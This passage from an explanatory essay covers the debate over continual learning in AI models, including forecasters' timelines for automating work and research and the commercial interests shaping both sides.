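Patel's interviews in late 2025 strengthened the case for slower progress. On 17 October, he published one with Andrej Karpathy titled *AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. He expected a major change in the algorithms behind language models and thought continual learning was "three or four or five" big papers away, according to Transformer.

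In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, published on 25 November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning but gave a broader diagnosis. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he considered this fundamental. If he is right, a better memory alone would not be enough, because a model could remember an experience and still draw the wrong lesson from it.

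Other leaders weigh scaling and new ideas differently. In John D. Cook's undated collection of quotations, *AGI, ASI, A*I*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that AGI may need one or two big innovations. He described his company's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and bet that AGI would require both. In the same collection, Amodei says that simply extrapolating the rate of improvement suggests AGI by 2026 or 2027. He and Douglas had also been publicly optimistic about continual learning. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, is more cautious, saying "it's hard to know what we need".

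Karpathy soon changed his mind about how useful coding agents are. In October he had dismissed AI agents as "slop", but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5 and similar models, which made fewer mistakes per step. Karpathy may still believe that AI needs new algorithms, since an agent can become very useful without them.

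In December 2025, Patel thought companies would release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. That range, from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, includes his earlier date of 2032. He expected progress to be gradual, as it has been with in-context learning since GPT-3, and competitors to copy any early success.

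By mid-2026, he was describing a much earlier start for learning on the job. In his scenario for the end of 2027, an AI works with a user for a week, the user approves the result, and training moves what the model learned into its weights. Most improvement then comes from use after release. He presented this as a possibility and gave no odds, and the AI in the scenario still can't match a human in every white-collar job. But he no longer thought architecture was the main obstacle, and he considered several training methods promising.

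After the August debate, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automated research could speed up progress several times over, a claim he had been sceptical of before. But Patel still held his view of notes. Four days earlier, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he had repeated the saxophone example and argued that experience eventually has to go into the "brain".

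### Commercial interests

AI companies benefit when investors believe that existing methods will soon automate valuable work. Wiblin puts the industry's spending on data centres and other capital at about $600 billion in 2026, which only very large revenues could recoup. Amodei, Clark and Douglas therefore have a reason to sound confident, although they also know more than outsiders about unpublished results.

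The other side has money at stake too. Sutskever's company is built on the premise that new research is needed. In April 2026, the venture-capital firm a16z published Aubakirova and Bornstein's *Why We Need Continual Learning* on its website. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents Engram, a start-up that wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

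These interests give some idea of what to expect from companies, though they don't make either side wrong. Patel points out that customers can now switch from one coding model to another at almost no cost. A model that had learned a customer's business for months would be much harder to replace, so its developer could charge more. Companies would also want to release such a model early, because it would learn more with every month of use.

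If so, the fact that no leading company has released such a product is modest evidence that none has a reliable method. It doesn't rule out a recent success, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Patel says Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June.

The first customers would probably be large organisations, because personal copies of a model are inefficient to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 has to generate more than 2,400 answers at a time to use its chips well. A big company could send that many requests at once to its own changing copy, but a copy serving one person might need more than a hundred times as much computation per answer, unless its changes fit into a small addition to weights shared with other users.

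### The milestone decides much of the dispute

Forecasters who seem to disagree about learning on the job are often predicting different events.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date of forecast | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| A small business's taxes, a week's work | Patel, June 2025 | 2028 |
| Programming better than the best engineers | Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Early 2028 |
| All of AI research | Greenblatt, August 2026 | 2030 or 2031 |
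| Learning any white-collar job as a person does | Kokotajlo, June 2025 | End of 2028 |
| The same | Patel, June 2025 | 2032 |
| Beating people at every job, including learning it | Greenblatt, August 2026 | 2033 |

Greenblatt's last date is a year later than Patel's, even though Patel is known for saying that models lack something essential. They disagree mainly about the order of events. Greenblatt expects AI to automate research while it still learns less efficiently than the best people, and to catch up within about a year. Patel originally argued that learning would come first and that the large economic effects would follow from it.

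For programming, the evidence from 2026 favours those who thought notes and tests would help a lot. AI research is a harder case because only small experiments give quick feedback. Jobs such as running a company or a political campaign give the least feedback, because they can't be repeated a thousand times from the same starting point and the results may take years.

Greenblatt thinks models can prepare for such jobs without practising them. Developers would train them in many different simulations where they have to learn quickly, resources are limited and mistakes have lasting effects. The models would then pick up an engineer's job at a chip factory from context, much as they now do with an unfamiliar program. He notes that models have improved a lot since GPT-4 even in fields where results are hard to check.

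Patel doubts that the skill transfers that far. Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when people use it on long ones. Patel asks why training should carry over from office exercises to building a business if it doesn't carry over even from short tasks to long ones. He compares such a model to a brilliant graduate suddenly put in charge of negotiating with Iran. Greenblatt answers that a good generalist with some time to prepare would do a decent job. The closest thing to a public test is AI agents running real shops. Their early results support Patel's doubts, though the best-known shop used a model much weaker than the strongest of 2026.
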